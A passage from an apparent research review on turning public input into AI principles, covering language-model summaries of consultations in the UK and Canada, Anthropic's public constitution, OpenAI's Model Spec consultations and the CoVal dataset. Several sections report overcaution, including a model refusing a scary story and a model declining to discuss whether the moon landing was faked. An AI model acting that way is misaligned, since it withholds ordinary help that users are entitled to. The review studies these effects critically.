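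The trained judge produced all these scores, not the participants. It may give low scores to hesitant or oddly worded answers whatever the summary contains, and comparing with the random groups doesn't rule this out because those groups consist mostly of ordinary answers. Asking the people in each minority to rate the summaries would be a better test. Some gap is also reasonable, since a short summary of how AI has changed people's lives can leave out rarely mentioned topics such as kombucha.

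The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may represent minorities better. But the average gap was similar for every model, from a tiny open one to GPT-5 (0.031 to 0.040), so greater capability alone may not close it.

### The order of the answers

Sources disagree about whether a model gives more weight to answers near the beginning or end of its input. Zhu and colleagues list "order bias" among the problems they identify in their paper's introduction, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the paper as evidence that summaries are sensitive to order. But the main text of Zhu and colleagues' paper reports no meaningful effect.

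The paper's appendix supports the main text. The researchers had GPT-5 mini and a mid-sized Qwen model summarize the first 500 answers, and then all 1,000, to each of the two questions in the minority study. They calculated how well the summaries represented the answers at each position in the list. The scores rose and fell without a consistent trend, so the claim in the introduction appears to be a mistake.

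This test could detect a general preference for early or late answers, but not every effect of order. Shuffling the same answers might still change a model's summary, even if no position has an advantage on average. A project can easily check this by summarizing its answers in several random orders and looking for claims that appear in only some of the summaries.

### The UK government's Consult

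The UK government runs about 500 to 600 public consultations a year. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analyzing one by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000. The Incubator, a government team, built a tool called Consult to speed this up. Consult first proposes themes for each question, then officials revise them, and finally a language model assigns the answers to the revised themes, which resembles applying a codebook.

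*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the answers among themselves and checked all of Consult's assignments. They left the assignments unchanged for 60 percent of answers and took a median of 23 seconds per answer. The average F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation. However, the officials saw Consult's choices before making their own, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so the score is probably too high.

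Makinson and colleagues concluded that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. Most themes moved by one place or less, but in four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. In the question they chose as an illustration, the officials' corrections reversed the top two themes, with one falling from 318 mentions to 250 and the other rising from 277 to 329. That reversal would change the result of a public-input project that kept only the most common value.

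Consult was worst at recognizing ideas that were not on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for the officials. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they were replacing "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as giving none. The officials sometimes used the label by mistake or to mark negative answers. But when they looked again, they found most of the missing ideas had been on a longer list of themes that Consult generated before the final list was agreed. They could not have traced the loss to that step if the tool had summarized the responses in one pass.

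The UK government later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that sorting them took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At 23 seconds per response, experts could check about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7 percent. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* confirms that the evaluation used a sample.

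The announcement also compares Consult favorably with people, because it matched at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups matched each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison is unfair, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. Suppose a third group of experts matched each of the others 55 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 35 percent of responses. The third group would match at least one of the others 75 percent of the time (55 + 55 − 35) without being any more accurate. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult still does better on them, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

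Officials value consistency as well as speed. One of the Scottish reviewers told the evaluators that Consult "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent", because people bring different expectations to the same answers. The tool applies one interpretation throughout, so it will also repeat any misreading. The reviewers wanted to stop checking every response but were reluctant to trust the results without any human checks. In an earlier announcement, the UK government said officials would soon stop reviewing every response to major consultations individually, but would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses into them. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

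### Canada's AI strategy consultation

Canada's government used language models to sort public input and help write a report on it. In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public about a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarizes 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 respondents, along with 32 reports from an expert task force. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the material into themes, and people reviewed the results at several stages. The department used the models' output in the report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly".

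ISED describes the process as thorough, unbiased and months faster than traditional methods. It reports a success rate of at least 90 percent in categorizing answers but does not explain how it measured success. That figure also does not measure the accuracy of the written summary. The summary does not give the number of people behind each opinion, so when it reports that "many advocated" heavy investment in talent and infrastructure, a reader can't tell whether "many" means 200 or 5,000.

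The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost criticizes ISED in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* for not publishing its prompts, classification criteria or procedures for human review. Attard-Frost also argues that the summary turns conflicting demands, such as strong regulation and rapid adoption, into a "false consensus". The law professor Michael Geist (2026) makes a similar complaint in *An Illusion of Consensus* about ISED's summary of the expert reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist says these disagreements largely disappeared from the summary.

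Geist also used language models to summarize the expert reports, but asked them for areas of disagreement as well as the main themes. The difference between the two summaries may come from the instructions or from officials' editing, so it does not show that language models inevitably smooth over conflict. ISED's summary of the public's answers mentions a split between optimism about AI and skepticism about its risks, but gives no numbers.

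In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers by counting keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. Only 21 percent mentioned productivity, although ISED's summary had featured it prominently.

Keyword counts are a rough measure because they record topics rather than opinions, and some of the words came from the questions. One question asked about the "business enabling environment", for example, so a count could have treated an answer that repeated the phrase as a concern about environmental harm. Still, BetaKit could attempt a recount only because ISED had published the answers. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa gives the department credit for publishing them and for disclosing its use of AI.

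### Improving minority coverage

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Aghaebe and colleagues describe earlier research in which models had to work out how common each opinion was before writing the summary. Larger models then covered minority opinions better, but the method was less reliable with smaller models, which were less accurate at counting. A project that has already coded its answers can give the model the correct counts.

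Another option is to have the model summarize a sample of the answers instead of all of them. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) classifies opinions and then draws a small stratified sample, which keeps the balance between the different kinds. The paper reports that the resulting summaries reflect the range of opinions better than standard ones and give less emphasis to the majority. If 1 percent of people hold a view, a stratified sample of 100 answers can always include an answer from that group, whereas a simple random sample would often include none. But this works only if the classification identifies the view, so organizers still have to check the classification.

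Organizers can also test a finished summary for gaps. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats each statement as a voter who approves of other statements with similar embeddings, then looks for voters whom the summary represents poorly. When an algorithm chose ten of 75 comments from the consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, as a summary, the method found that the ten underrepresented requests for better traffic flow. Like other checks based on embeddings, the method is better at finding a missing topic than a missing side of an argument.

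The most cautious approach is to select participants' own statements, as Hafid and colleagues do. They left model-written summaries out of their study, noting that such summaries have their own biases. A list of original statements can still omit a minority's views, but participants wrote every sentence in it and can vote on one another's statements. Organizers could put that list at the top of a report and use a model's summary only to explain it.

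## Rewriting public views as instructions

Developers can rarely train a model on a statement exactly as participants wrote it, even if participants strongly supported it. *Beyond Preferences*, which used a language model to turn people's comments into principles, found that many comments were too closely tied to one prompt, combined several ideas or were too informal. One person, asked what principles an AI should follow, wanted it to be friendly and uplifting and to remember past conversations, and added "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses" and "Always be respectful."

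The published example splits this answer into three principles. The request for respect is missing, though the paper may have shortened the example. The request about vile responses also changed from what the participant wanted to see to a principle that AI "should not provide" such responses to anyone, which would include a historian who asks for examples of wartime propaganda.

Whoever rewrites a public view as a rule has to decide whether the rule should describe good behavior or forbid bad behavior, how widely it should apply, whether it sets a limit or a goal, and what happens when it conflicts with another rule. Developers have had little independent guidance on writing documents that set out such rules, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

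### What "Choose the response that is most" adds

Anthropic's 2023 project settled several of these questions with its "Choose the response that" template. Three of the resulting principles show what this can change:

| Earlier statement | Principle | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "Choose the response that is most respectful" | A standard that an answer could meet became a quality to maximize |
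| "The AI should not lie" | Choose the response that is "as truthful as possible" | A ban became a goal |
| "The AI should never sexually harass users" | A principle about what users might view as harassment | A rule about conduct became a rule about how users see it |

The statement about lying is probably the source of the principle beside it, but the difference between them matters even if it isn't. Suppose someone has written a poem for a funeral and asks for help with the punctuation. An answer that corrects the commas without mentioning that the poem is weak contains no lie. But a feedback model selecting the answer that is "as truthful as possible" might choose one that also criticizes the poem.

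Respect has no obvious upper limit either. Most people who want an AI to be respectful would be satisfied with a polite warning that a business plan will probably fail, but a feedback model might rate a more flattering answer as more respectful. The harassment principle has a different problem, because it depends on guessing how users will react. Some users might object to a frank answer about sexual health even though it harasses nobody.

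The template has the greatest effect on statements that were meant as limits. If participants wanted an AI not to be too scary, their limit and the public principle about scariness would treat pairs of answers differently:

| The two answers | A limit on scariness | "Choose the response that is least scary" |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | No preference | Prefers the milder answer |
| Only one acceptable | Prefers the acceptable answer | Prefers the acceptable answer |
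| Neither acceptable | Rejects both | Prefers the milder answer |

Most pairs of answers to everyday questions would belong in the top row, where the limit gives no reason to prefer either answer, but the feedback model still has to choose one. If the 2023 project used as many comparisons as Anthropic's original experiment, about 2,400 of them would have applied this principle, and many would have rewarded mildness for its own sake. That would fit the trained model's refusal to tell a scary story, although a single refusal can't show which principle caused it.

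The bottom row matters more for serious harms. When both answers would help someone hurt another person, the comparison rewards one of them anyway.

One remedy is to let the feedback model abstain. *Beyond Preferences* did this when testing its candidate principles, so that the model did not have to choose an answer when a principle was irrelevant to the conversation. A developer could do the same in training and discard the comparisons in which both answers stay within the limit. Another remedy is to write the exception into the rule, for example by allowing frightening content when a user asks for it. But participants may not have wanted that exception, so someone would need to ask them.

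### Positive and negative wording

A rule can tell a model what to aim for ("most reliable") or what to avoid ("least unreliable"). In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how such choices affect the results. They collected 185 rules from AI research, psychology and the statements in Anthropic's public project. A language model rewrote each as a principle beginning "Choose the response that", and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Of these, 88.5 percent needed no changes. They corrected "Choose the response that seems like a friend" because the assistant, not the response, was supposed to seem like a friend.

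The researchers argue that having a model do the rewriting reduces the influence of their own biases. Rewriting this way can still change what a rule covers. In their example, a rule against sharing "personal user data" becomes a rule against disclosing "any personal information", which would also cover a president's date of birth.

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested which principles matched human preferences, using 1,800 conversations in which a person had already chosen the better of two responses. A small model, Llama-3-8B, chose between the same responses using each of the 185 principles in turn, making 333,000 choices. It agreed with the person 57.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 62.5 percent of the time with the best principle.

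Positively worded principles matched people's choices more often, with an odds ratio of 1.27. The odds are the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match, so

odds ratio = odds for positive principles / odds for negative principles.

If negative principles matched people's choices 55 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 would put positive ones at about 61 percent. The paper describes this as "27% more likely" to match, which makes a gap of six percentage points sound larger than it is. Principles about behavior ("Provide a reliable response") also did better than principles about character ("Be a reliable assistant"), but only by about one point.

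The six-point gap may reflect differences in subject matter rather than wording. The researchers labeled existing principles as positive or negative, and the two kinds often concerned different subjects. The three principles that matched people least included ones about not giving financial advice and being cautious with medical advice. Most conversations involve neither, so those principles could hardly do better than guessing, however they were worded. A fairer test would write every principle both ways and apply both versions to the same responses.

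The researchers also trained two versions of a small model, one on all 58 of Anthropic's own principles and one on 15 of them. Both versions answered 300 prompts, and a separate model judged whether their answers followed each principle better than the original model's did. This time, negative wording seemed to work better. Eight of the ten highest-scoring principles were worded negatively, while eight of the ten lowest-scoring were worded positively. The trained model's answers won 63 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 25 percent on putting humanity first.

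Subject matter could also explain this result. Four of the eight successful negative principles are the near-copies about offending people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. The training conversations all came from a collection about harm, so training mostly taught the models to be cautious. Cautious refusals are rarely aggressive but not very friendly either, and the friendliness principle was among the worst performers.

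Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46 percent of comparisons, slightly less than if training had made no difference. They still did better than the original model on standard safety tests, so training on a list of principles can make a model safer without making its answers fit most of the list. The version trained on 15 principles did about as well as the one trained on 58. Removing many principles from a public list may therefore not affect safety test results, though those tests would not detect the loss of, say, a request for more creativity.

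The two experiments are compatible because the first tested whether a principle picks the response that people prefer, and the second tested whether a trained model's answers follow the principle. An organizer needs to know both, because a positive version that captures what participants wanted is of little use if training does not change the model's behavior, and the model may easily follow a negative version that describes only part of what they wanted.

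### How far a rule should reach

General and specific principles are useful for different purposes. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe earlier research by Kundu and colleagues in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless models, while specific principles gave finer control over behavior. Public input is often too general or too specific for the intended purpose. It includes requests as vague as "be good" and complaints about a single response, from which it is unclear what other responses a rule should cover.

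In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user asks the model to explain a topic in depth but forgets to name the topic. One response only asks what the topic is. The other also promises simple language, examples and a summary, and an annotator slightly prefers this second response because it offers a structured plan. The software derives the principle "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness" from this preference.

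The principle omits the fact that the annotator was judging a reply to someone who wanted depth. Applied to a question about the capital of Peru, it would favor an outline over the word "Lima". Adding "when the user asks for a detailed explanation" would keep the principle closer to the evidence. The software later tested how well each principle predicted annotators' choices in other conversations, so one that often favored needless outlines should have scored badly.

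### Building principles from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* presents a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses only people's choices between two responses and has a language model propose principles that could explain those choices. The newer method also uses the reasons people gave.

The paper uses a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", to show why annotators' reasons help. One response asks the user to rephrase the problem in English, and a longer one asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the longer response because they found the shorter one "a little snarky" and thought that asking for English was dismissive. That reason leads to a principle about tone. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail and write a principle about completeness instead.

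A language model first rewrites each reason as one or more possible principles, and software groups the similar ones. The model then summarizes the five principles nearest the center of each group, and the software ranks the summaries by how well they predict people's choices between responses. A separate set of principles comes from a survey in which people described their values directly. Those principles can't predict such choices, so the software ranks them by how similar the statements in each group are. The study's final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

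The researchers showed this constitution and one made with the earlier method to 51 people. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three rated it higher for moral grounding, two rated the older one higher and six rated them equally. Fewer people, 25 of the 51, rated the new constitution higher on whether a diverse society could accept it. The paper reports this result as a 71 percent win rate, which excludes ties.

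These results do not show that collecting reasons made the difference, because half of the new constitution came from the survey of values, which the older method did not use. When people explained their preferences, all 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution. Those subjects were much more common in the survey than in the annotators' reasons; fairness, for example, appeared in 11.5 percent of survey answers and 0.7 percent of reasons. Separating the two effects would require testing a constitution built only from reasons.

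The study does give organizers a good argument for asking both kinds of question. People reacting to particular responses seldom complain about dangers that the model already avoids, so principles based only on their reactions will leave out those dangers. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and tried 100 provocative prompts. The model with the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its responses, compared with 37 percent for the other model. The two models scored about the same on a test of general knowledge.

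When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new method lost its advantage, and the older method's principles scored higher on fairness. The paper also warns against treating the software's scores as public support, because the people affected have never seen the principles it scores.

### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

OpenAI's August 2025 project started with people's reactions to particular responses and used them to work toward changes in the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Three of the responses represented different opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their rankings in their own language.

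OpenAI then had a reasoning model read the Model Spec and rank the same four responses. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of responses, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, and a typical participant disagreed with the ranker on roughly one of the six pairs per prompt. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

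The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI had trained the ranker on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Its rankings might have matched participants' nearly as often without the Model Spec. Running the ranker with no rules, or with altered ones, would show how much of the agreement depended on the Model Spec.

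The choice of model also matters. OpenAI notes, for example, that different readings of "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings. Two models could both follow this rule even if one takes it to require an equally forceful essay for every side and the other adds a correction to an essay that contains false claims.

OpenAI recommends that future research test how much the results vary between models, and Kyrychenko and colleagues raise the same concern about relying on Llama-3-8B. Large differences would not be surprising, since models given identical instructions for coding answers have applied the same codes at quite different rates. A project could measure this variation by giving several models the same rule and pairs of responses, then counting how often their choices differ. If they often differ, the project should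 rewrite the rule before training or add examples that show which reading the participants intended.

### Two routes to a proposed change

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In the automated one, a reasoning model analyzed where participants and the ranker disagreed and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then applied the revised text, and the software kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. One version processed large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another processed one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

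In the other route, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each proposal.

In one conversation, the user hinted at suicide, and the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize the hint. The automated process missed this, and OpenAI says it could not reliably match this kind of reasoning. But a researcher can't read everything if the number of participants grows from a thousand to a million, whereas the automated process can handle hundreds of thousands of rankings.

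The automated route is also partly circular, because the ranker that helped identify the disagreements is then used to test whether a proposal has fixed them. A phrase could improve the score because of how one model processes it, without expressing the participants' views any better. Testing the proposal with a different model would be a partial check. The researcher's route is less prone to this problem because proposals are checked against people's explanations, but one person's judgment determines which proposals are made.

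OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals from either route. People who ranked responses to a political prompt, for example, did not see the general rule OpenAI drew from their rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant. It also concedes that moving from explanations about single conversations to a general rule is "not an exact science", and that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects on the model.

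### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications of existing rules from changes of principle. One proposal it adopted, quoted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), clarifies a rule on political content. Under the earlier text, "General persuasive political content is allowed" unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The word "general" could refer to the audience or the subject, so it was unclear whether the rule allowed a speech supporting a particular candidate.

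The new text allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" and explicitly covers content about a specific politician, party or campaign. It still bans manipulation. The new wording resolves the ambiguity, but dropping the word "persuasive" makes the permission slightly broader.

Two other proposals went no further at the time:

| Proposal | Public support | Decision | Reason |
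|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many participants | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | A large share of participants | Deferred | More research and product work needed on safeguards |

OpenAI's reason for refusing the first is persuasive. Someone who ranks four responses to one prompt can judge whether a tailored political message seems harmless, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. The project did not ask participants to consider such effects, or to weigh support for erotica against risks such as harm to children or emotional dependence on the model.

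That is also a weakness in the project's design, because on both subjects the company considered trade-offs it had not put to the public, then cited them as reasons for not acting on the public's answers. It could have told a second group of participants about the risk of mass targeting and asked whether they still wanted the change. Of these three proposals, the company adopted only the one that clarified an existing rule. The deferred proposal already matched the company's earlier intentions, according to OwnYourAI, so the refusal is the clearest case of the public and the company wanting different things.

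The wording changed again during internal review, when researchers revised the proposals by hand and reviewers considered safety policy, other planned changes and whether a model could reliably tell what users intended. Publishing each proposal's wording from before and after review would let outsiders distinguish changes that participants inspired from those that staff added.

### The 2026 Model Spec and conflicts between values

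The October 2026 reorganization of the Model Spec makes it harder to trace what the public contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found many sections moved or reworded, often a few words at a time. The political wording from 2025 may therefore not survive exactly, but Mowshowitz found that the order of authority was essentially the same and that the strictest prohibitions had not changed.

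Objectivity, one of the subjects on which participants agreed most with the ranker, is still a strong default. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), explains that users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a side, but that the model should not take one based on a guess about what a user would prefer.

The new Model Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on context and oversight in the same update. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated loving humanity and being curious, which used to have their own sections, as matters of style. The public may also think tone is important. In the survey of values that *Beyond Preferences* uses, 25.5 percent of answers mentioned tone, which ranked second among the six themes counted, behind factual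 accuracy and ahead of safety and fairness.

A clear advantage of the longer format over Anthropic's list is that it can explain what to do when two values conflict. Suppose a user wants to send an angry email that they may later regret. "Choose the response that is most helpful" favors writing the email, and "Choose the response that is most caring" might favor refusing. The 2026 Model Spec addresses this case in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as the user's decision.

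OpenAI wrote that compromise, and a different company could reasonably have given more weight to preventing harm. Participants in a public-input project could settle such conflicts themselves if organizers showed them the two values together and several ways of balancing them. Their answers could also supply better examples for the Model Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new version have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The 2025 participants ranked responses to prompts that OpenAI had chosen because the right behavior was debatable, and the prompts that divided them most would be good candidates for new examples.

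## How far the choices change the model

A different merge or cut-off can visibly change a list of principles, but a model trained on the new list might still behave much like one trained on the old list. Few studies have tested how much such changes affect a model's behavior. The best-known test is Anthropic's 2023 project, whose models are now several generations old.

### Anthropic's two models

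Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. They used the same human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, number of steps and random seed for both. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped.

The two models were almost equally capable:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
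| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

For the last two rows, paid raters chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores rate the models based on these choices. A 22-point gap means raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time, so even the one statistically significant difference is small. It is also slightly unclear which model that difference favors, because the measure is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table. The text is probably right, in which case raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless.

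The models differed more on social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test whose questions give too little information to answer. For example, the model might have to say which of two people is bad with technology, knowing only that one is older than the other. A biased model follows the stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which only the public constitution mentions.

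The researchers compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". With either constitution, the model's answers resembled those of liberals more than those of conservatives. But the public model resembled every group less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's principles about impartiality. The same tendency might explain part of its success on BBQ, where declining to guess is the right answer.

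The public model was also more willing to discuss controversial facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. When a user complained about someone with too many items in the quick checkout line, the public model suggested giving people "the benefit of the doubt", while the other said it would not be constructive to judge a stranger's shopping. When asked whether murder should be legal, the public model argued against it and the other declined to engage.

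These examples are consistent with the differences between the constitutions, but two of the researchers had read both documents and written prompts meant to make the models respond differently. The examples therefore show that the models could differ, but they don't show how often.

### What the comparison cannot isolate

Any difference between the two models could come from any of the ways their constitutions differ. The public's list is longer, more positive and less repetitive than Anthropic's, and the comparison shows the combined effect of these differences. To isolate the effect of merging, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on the roughly 113 principles the public's list would have had without merging. Isolating the effect of clustering would have required another model, trained on statements chosen with different opinion groups.

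The researchers also trained each model only once. Two models trained on the same constitution with different random seeds would differ a little too, and the researchers did not measure by how much. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether a result like the 22-point gap reflects the constitutions at all.

The training prompts may also have hidden some effects. Both models learned from the same harmful requests, and Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles would have worked better. A principle about accessibility, for instance, has little influence if no training prompt involves a person with a disability. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its principles.

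### How OpenAI cleaned and pruned its criteria

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, shows the effect of one choice, pruning, more directly because it includes two versions of the same public input. Hitzig and colleagues used both versions to score answers but did not train a model on either, so the comparison shows how pruning affects a measurement of what people want.

For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria and could add their own. Language models then removed entries that did not follow the instructions (such as "+1"), were unclear, had little to do with the prompt or contradicted themselves. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

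In one rejected entry, a participant asked the model to "be neutral and take a position on one side". The cleaning software treated this as a contradiction, but the participant may have wanted an answer that sets out both sides fairly and then reaches a conclusion. Another participant asked for almost exactly that in response to the prompt on universal basic income, and that criterion was kept because it was worded more clearly.

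The full version keeps all the remaining criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even where they conflict. For the core version, a language model, with some human review, reworded every criterion as something an answer should do and merged overlapping ones. It then kept up to four criteria per prompt, choosing the ones with the highest average ratings that didn't conflict with each other. About 95 percent of prompts ended up with four.

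Deciding which criteria are compatible also takes judgment. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one core criterion, the model should be neutral in tone and avoid personal opinions, and under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would think these conflict.

### How CoVal scores an answer

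In the full version, an answer's score is

score = sum over satisfied criteria of (average rating × ⁴√number of raters) / highest achievable score.

The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much. Suppose a prompt has three criteria:

| Criterion | Raters | Average rating | Contribution if satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites studies (ready-made) | 16 | +6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
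| Explains the history (written in) | 1 | +10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Lectures the user (ready-made) | 16 | −3 | −3 × 2 = −6 |

The best possible answer cites studies, explains the history and doesn't lecture, for a total of 22 points. An answer that only cites studies scores 12/22, or 0.55, and one that only explains the history scores 10/22, or 0.45. An answer that cites studies but lectures scores 6/22, or 0.27.

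In this example, one participant has almost as much influence as sixteen. That can easily happen in CoVal because participants never saw one another's written-in criteria, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. People probably rate their own criteria highly, while an average of sixteen ratings tends to be more moderate. If the formula didn't include the number of raters, explaining the history would count for more than citing studies (10 against 6). If it used the square root instead of the fourth root, citing studies would count for more than twice as much as explaining the history (24 against 10).

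The full version also gives more weight to points that its criteria repeat. Four of the 13 criteria for basic income are about evidence or examples from places that have tried it, so an answer with good examples can earn credit four times. The core version merges most of this into one criterion. Its score is the share of criteria that the answer satisfies, so with four criteria, each is worth a quarter.

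Changing the criteria can also change how far apart two models appear. On the prompt about family beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5 Chat met two. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to a criterion, such as the one about encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, could remove it and compare the models again. Removing that criterion would shrink GPT-5 Thinking's lead on this prompt from 50 percentage points to 33.

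### Did pruning matter?

To find out whether the scores matched people's preferences, the researchers recruited 982 people, including 685 from the original study, and tested 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, a language model took the answer the original participants had ranked highest and rewrote it in two ways. One rewrite added as many as three criteria from the full version, and the other was meant only to make the answer more helpful and clear. Participants then ranked the original and the two rewrites.

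The answer with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better. The full version put 75 percent of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core version 76 percent. The two versions agreed on about 90 percent of pairs.

Three answers to each of 140 prompts made 420 pairs, so the two versions disagreed on about 42. Leaving ties aside, the core version was right on about 23 of those and the full version on about 19, a difference small enough to be chance. These results could mean that cutting about 15 criteria to four loses almost nothing, because the most highly rated criteria already capture most of what people want.

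The other reading is that the average hides the cases where people disagree. On the basic-income prompt, for example, participants overall favored an answer that took "a clear, one‑sided stance" over a purely balanced summary. They also favored an answer that presented both sides and let users decide. The full version includes both preferences, but the core version includes only the second. Anyone who saw only the core version would think participants simply wanted balance.

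On the prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, the core version omits both sides of a conflict among participants. Some wanted relevant Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version does include a request for simple analogies or metaphors. On a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, participants favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold the user, and the core version includes neither.

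The validation study was poorly suited to detecting such losses because all three answers to a prompt came from the same text and probably took a similar position on the most disputed question. If none of the answers about basic income takes a side, a scoring sheet loses nothing by omitting the request to take one.

The original study was a better test in this respect because its four answers to each prompt came from different viewpoints. The full version matched 61 percent of the crowd's ordering, and the core version matched 58 percent. But the participants wrote their criteria after seeing those same answers, which may have favored the full version because it contains more of their specific comments. Hitzig and colleagues also warn against comparing the two studies directly.

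The first reading is probably right for most pairs of similar answers. The evidence is much weaker for contested prompts, where a choice about pruning would matter most. Reporting the results separately for prompts that divided participants would help settle the question. Disagreement on one pair in ten also matters, because a model trained on these scores would get the opposite signal on each of those pairs.

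### Training on a pruned list

Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on a full list of 58 principles and on a version pruned to 15, though the list came from Anthropic rather than the public. To prune it, they used software to look for principles that tended to lead to the same choice of answers. On safety tests, the main difference was that the model trained on the shorter list better resisted tricks meant to draw out harmful answers (0.68 against 0.58).

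Their results also allow a rough test of whether a principle's share of the list affects how well the model follows it. The pruned list still included Anthropic's four nearly identical principles about offending people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. Their combined share rose from 7 to 27 percent of the list, and the trained model's average win rate on them against the original model rose from 57.2 to 61.5 percent. The pruned list also kept four of the principles that the models followed worst, including one about putting humanity first. Their share rose by the same amount, but the average win rate on them fell from 27.4 to 25.9 percent.

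Each win rate comes from only 300 prompts, so changes of a few points could be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, because giving a principle more weight does little if the training material rarely involves it. The training conversations were all about harm, so the model had many chances to learn to avoid offense but few to learn to put humanity first.

### Varying how public ratings are processed

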